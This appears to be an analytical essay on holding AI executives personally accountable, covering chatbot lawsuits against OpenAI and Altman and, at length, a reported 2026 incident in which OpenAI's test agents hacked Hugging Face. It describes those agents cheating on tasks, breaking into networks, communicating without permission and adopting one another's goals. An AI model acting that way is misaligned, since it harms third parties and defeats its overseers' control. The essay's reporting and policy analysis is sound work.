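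The prosecution stopped these two people for reasons that have little to do with how a large AI developer makes decisions. They ran a small business built on other companies' models, and they personally wrote the instructions that led to their convictions. They more or less were the company, so their legal exposure can't be separated from the company's.

Their sentences might have frightened other chatbot companies, but ComplexDiscovery gives no example of one that changed its product as a result. In December 2025, three months after the verdict, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. If other companies became stricter in 2026, the draft rules would explain it at least as well as the verdict. A competitor could most easily respond to the verdict by not putting such instructions in writing, which would not make its chatbot any safer.

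### The ChatGPT suits name Sam Altman

Families and a state government have also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, leaving about a week for safety testing. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use.

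| Date | Accusation | Target | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raine family's suit | The company and Altman | Described planned changes the same day and launched parental controls in September |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits in California | The company and Altman | Began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February |
| April 2026 | Florida's criminal investigation | The company | Denied responsibility |
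| June 2026 | Florida's civil suit | The company and Altman | Pointed to its protections for minors |

OpenAI reacted to the Raine suit so quickly that the suit, or the publicity around it, almost certainly had some effect. But the family blamed the company and Altman for the same decisions at the same time, so separating the effect of naming Altman would require a similar suit that didn't name him. The closest case is Character.AI, which made similar changes when its former founders were defendants and its current managers weren't.

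Some of the changes also had other causes. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, before the Raine family sued, because it was launching a newer model. It brought GPT-4o back when users complained. It announced its plan to estimate users' ages on the day bereaved parents testified to the Senate.

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said. OpenAI's spokeswoman Kate Waters replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

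Florida's criminal investigation is into OpenAI as a company, but prosecutors have also asked who worked there. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the records they subpoenaed. These include charts of OpenAI's executives, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting, and every version of its policies on users who threaten to harm others. Prosecutors could use these records to work out who was in charge when a policy changed. A law that named a responsible person in advance would have saved them some of this work.

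Uthmeier later widened the investigation after a man accused of killing two University of South Florida students allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The investigation was still open in September, The Capitolist reported, and prosecutors had not announced charges against anyone at OpenAI.

Uthmeier's civil suit of 1 June accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting commercial gain ahead of safety and marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. But ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* names only OpenAI when it describes the fraudulent misrepresentation claim. Whether that claim also covers Altman affects his personal risk, because a company can reimburse an officer much more easily for negligence than for fraud.

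OpenAI replied that it was adding protections for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents. It had launched both before Florida sued, so the suit can't have caused them. At most, Florida's actions gave the company a reason to keep improving them.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI made much bigger changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 than after any of the ChatGPT suits, although nobody had threatened an officer with a penalty. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of internal models involved and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model behind the attack. It also paused some training of models intended for release and moved staff onto security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). OpenAI says these changes delayed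 its most advanced research at significant cost.

| Date in 2026 | Accusation | Target | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Other AI executives and Hugging Face demand details | The company | Shut down the models and promised a full technical report |
| September | Senators of both parties demand information | The company and its leaders | Altman declined to testify at a hearing on 30 September |
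| 29 September | An advocacy group's suit under California's computer-access law | The company | Called the suit "completely without merit" |
| 16 November | California's suit | Two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed defendants | No response in CyberScoop's first report |

OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the models before anyone had sued. The pressure in July came from publicity. Within days, AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026), and reporters were questioning OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the company was still investigating. Kelly reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI on 25 July for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

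OpenAI also had an interest in better containment regardless of the law, because on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to a cluster of its own research computers. OpenAI says it also made the changes because it was preparing for Astra, a more capable model, and had been developing many of the new training methods well before the attack.

Fear of liability may still have played a part. OpenAI's technical report says the company used outside lawyers in its response and that the security company CrowdStrike helped those lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help them keep the findings out of court. This suggests that OpenAI was thinking about lawsuits early on, but it doesn't show whether anyone feared a personal penalty or only one for the company.

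### Whom OpenAI's own account blames

OpenAI's explanation, published on 26 August, focused mostly on how the models had cheated, kept trying when a task was impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The company also blamed itself for leaving out safeguards that it used on its public products and for responding poorly to early warnings. Neither its summary nor its technical report names an employee or mentions discipline.

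The technical report describes one human decision that deserves more attention than it got. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and learned that the agents were using a message board and had found a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The July outage followed a week later.

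This complicates the idea that knowledge and power were always in different parts of the company. For at least one day, some people knew about the message board and had a say in whether the test continued. If they had expected to answer personally for that advice, they might have stopped the test or woken somebody senior. But it would be unfair to blame mainly the on-call staff, who didn't choose the test or decide to run it without the usual protections. Like the operators in Elish's cases, they were nearest to the machine when it went wrong. It would be fairer to blame the managers who approved the practice, but OpenAI has not identified them.

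There may be a good reason to leave out names. Software engineers often write accounts of failures that blame nobody, so that colleagues will admit mistakes. But outsiders then can't tell why people chose as they did. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report contains no employee's reasoning. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the agents' private reasoning many times, so readers know more about why an agent joined the attack than about why staff let the test go on.

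OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but "should have" is much closer to admitting fault, because a plaintiff alleging negligence has to prove what the company should have done.

OpenAI has promised rules on who can stop or restart a run. These would help create accountable officers if they give those people real authority. The company is also working on systems that would end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond. In a fast-moving attack, a reliable automatic shutdown may be more useful than a manager who is afraid of being blamed, although someone would still have to be responsible for whether it worked.

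### Who left, and whom California sued

The timing of Johannes Heidecke's departure as OpenAI's head of safety doesn't fit a punishment, though he is the most senior person whose exit might look like one. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported his exit on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes it as part of a wider leadership shake-up.

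By coincidence, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers that same day. If a law had named OpenAI's head of safety as responsible, the responsible person would have changed during the attack. The outgoing and incoming heads could have blamed each other, unless the law required a proper handover.

An executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over Heidecke's role. That executive might have more power than a separate head of safety, because they could change the research, but would also have more reason to approve a risky test. Europe's code of practice avoids this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people.

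Politicians have criticised OpenAI's leaders more directly than the courts have. In September, Senator Josh Hawley called their decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He invited Altman to testify at a Senate hearing at the end of the month, but Altman declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the day before the hearing, seeking a court order to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The group isn't asking for damages.

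California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards because its culture put growth ahead of safety. He is asking for civil penalties and an order to fix the danger. Unlike Florida, California did not name Altman as a defendant. It sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies it can't yet name. California courts let plaintiffs fill in the names later, so an OpenAI manager could still become a defendant. But lawyers use these placeholders routinely, so they probably frighten few people.

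Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and sent his office only redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026) asked the company for comment but reported no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If Bonta is right, a developer can protect its managers by not telling the state who made which decisions.

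### The three safety staff OpenAI fired

At the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that studied the agents' behaviour. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says it accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting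 and never removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't judge which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. The timing is unfortunate if OpenAI is right, but if the three dismissed employees are right, people who helped explain the attack lost their jobs, while the company has announced no penalty for anyone who approved the test.

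Either way, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about sharing what they know. The three wrote in an open letter that current employees were afraid to speak up, and that they themselves worried OpenAI would use the case to give outside auditors less access. California's whistleblower law may not protect employees who share information with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor an internal reporting channel. The outside auditor that OpenAI has promised to hire under the White House Accord will depend on employees who are willing to have the kind of conversations Korbak says he was fired for.
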